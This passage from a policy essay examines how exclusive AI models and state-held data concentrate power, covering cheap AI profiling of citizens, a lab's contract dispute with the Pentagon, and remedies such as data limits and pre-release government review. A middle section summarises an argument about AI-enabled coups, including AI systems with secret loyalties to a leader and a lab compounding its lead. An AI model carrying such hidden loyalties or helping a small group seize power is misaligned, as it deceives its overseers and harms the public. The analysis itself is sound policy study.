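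Both figures understate how far ahead the leading labs can be, because the labs also have models they haven't released. If a lab tests a model privately for three months and a downloadable equivalent appears three months after its release, outsiders are six months behind. They also need computers to run it. People can use a downloaded model to read someone's posts, but most of them can't use it on problems that take an enormous amount of computing.

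A brief advantage in inference can also create a lasting advantage in information. Someone who had recorded encrypted messages could read them after breaking the encryption, and replacing the encryption later wouldn't make those messages secret again. In finance, by contrast, a short lead in interpreting satellite images mostly brings short-lived profits.

### When the state has the data and the company has the model

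A government with enormous files used to need people to read them. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people full-time in a country of about 16 million, or one for every 180 inhabitants. At the same ratio, the US today would need about 1.9 million. Most citizens were safer than the size of the files implied, because nobody had time to study all the files.

AI removes much of this protection. Lermen and colleagues' agents investigated pseudonymous accounts for $1 to $4 each. At that price, profiling all of the roughly 270 million adults in the US would cost between $270 million and $1.1 billion, while the country spends around $100 billion a year on intelligence. Reading someone's location and payment records is a different task and could cost more, but even at ten times the price it would be affordable. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists,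 quoted in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), likewise says that the limit on surveillance used to be collection and is now analysis.

The data and the model are each worth more to someone who has the other, just as better information and better inference were for stock analysts. A lab can't profile the population without the records, and an agency that has them still needs a good model to interpret them. In February 2026 the government had access to the data and Anthropic had one of the best models, so the terms of their software contract mattered a great deal.

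But one company's refusal gives people little lasting protection. Amodei offered to help the department move smoothly to another supplier. An agency could also run a downloaded model on its own computers, where no company's terms would restrict it in practice. Summarising somebody's movements and purchases probably doesn't require the best model, so the protection may already be weaker than the 90-day lag suggests. The refusal did make the issue public and put it before the courts. To protect people for longer, Congress would have to limit what agencies may buy and how they may use it, whichever model they have.

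Replacing analysts with AI also removes people who might object. An agency that needs thousands of people to spy on political opponents runs a serious risk that some will refuse or tell a journalist. Whether an AI refuses depends on how its developer trained it and on what the contract allows.

### Could a small group use exclusive AI to seize power?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this last point in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that anyone seeking to seize power has always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running. AI that can do these jobs would remove the need to persuade people to do them. They worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, and about systems with secret loyalties built into them. They also worry that a few people, or even one, could have exclusive access to AI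 that surpasses human experts in strategy, cyberattacks and weapons development.

Even if leads in AI are short, a lab could use its AI to speed up its own research and pull further ahead. Suppose the leading lab is three months ahead when its AI triples the speed of its research, while its rivals continue as before. After six months, it has done 18 months' worth of research at the old speed and its rivals have done six, so its lead has grown from three months to 15.

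If rivals get the same boost when they reach the same point three months later, the lead stops growing at nine months' worth of research, and the rivals are still only three months behind on the calendar. The leading group's advantage then depends on how much it could do in three months with AI that nobody else has. A lead in cryptography might let it read a lot of other people's messages. Taking over a country would also require control of weapons, buildings and money, which take longer to acquire unless the group already runs the government.

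Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish what an AI can do from the power people give it, and they expect institutions to adopt AI slowly. They also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few hands, because that would itself concentrate power and make society more fragile. Their first argument is less reassuring if a head of government can order the army to adopt an AI quickly, and Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to change its terms.

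The two disputes offer a little evidence about who could do this. Three of the most advanced AI companies apparently stopped a line of research because an intelligence agency asked them to. That makes it hard to imagine an American lab using a secret model against its own government for long, and easier to imagine a government using one with a lab's help. On the other hand, the first court to rule on the president's ban on Anthropic ruled against it. Davidson and colleagues are considering systems much more capable than today's, so neither dispute directly tests their argument.

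### Remedies, and who gains from them

When power comes from exclusive data, the direct remedy is to limit what the holder may collect, buy and keep. A warrant requirement like the one in the bill before Congress would limit what federal agencies can buy. But brokers would still have the same records, and so would the large technology companies that collect their own. Only limits on collection or deadlines for deleting records would reduce what all of them hold.

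Another approach is to require the holder to share its data, which suits data that matter for competition between companies. The EU's Digital Markets Act, for example, requires dominant search engines to give rivals access to anonymised search data on fair terms. This weakens the feedback loop in which more users produce more click data, which improves the results and attracts more users. Sharing location or payment records would be a mistake, because every additional holder could identify the people in them. When data give someone power over individuals, fewer organisations should hold them and fewer records should be kept.

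The remedy for exclusive models is wider access. Labs could, for example, let outside cryptographers use their strongest models under supervision. OpenAI and Anthropic are instead adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. That is sensible while the weak encryption remains in use, but it means that only the labs' staff and the people they choose to admit can use the models to develop attacks. Wider access is also risky, because criminals could use the same models as defenders to find flaws. It also gives the most help to those who already have large amounts of data or computing power.

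Government access before release is a third option, and the US already has a version of it. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order in June called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, though he approves of the government's handling of the encryption problem.

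Such access means that somebody outside the company knows what a new model can do. Geo News reports that the NSA is considering going further, with a first look at any significant code-breaking discovery and security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work. One source said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own research. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, said, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," and expects the effort to fail because foreign companies would do the same work.

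If a secret review gave the NSA a first look at new ways to break encryption, and it succeeded, it would create a new concentration of power. The NSA already intercepts enormous amounts of communication, so it would add an exclusive advantage in inference to its exclusive advantage in information. It would also have conflicting interests, because it might want to use a weakness against foreigners that it should help Americans to fix. Because the review would be secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether the agency had held back a discovery for safety or for spying.

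A second reviewer without an intelligence role would reduce that conflict. The labs also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, about their progress on encryption. Congress could give the center a say in when to warn the public. It could also set a deadline for the government to disclose each weakness or justify further secrecy to an independent court. The deadline would be hard to choose, because organisations take years to replace encryption and rivals might need only months to find the same flaw.
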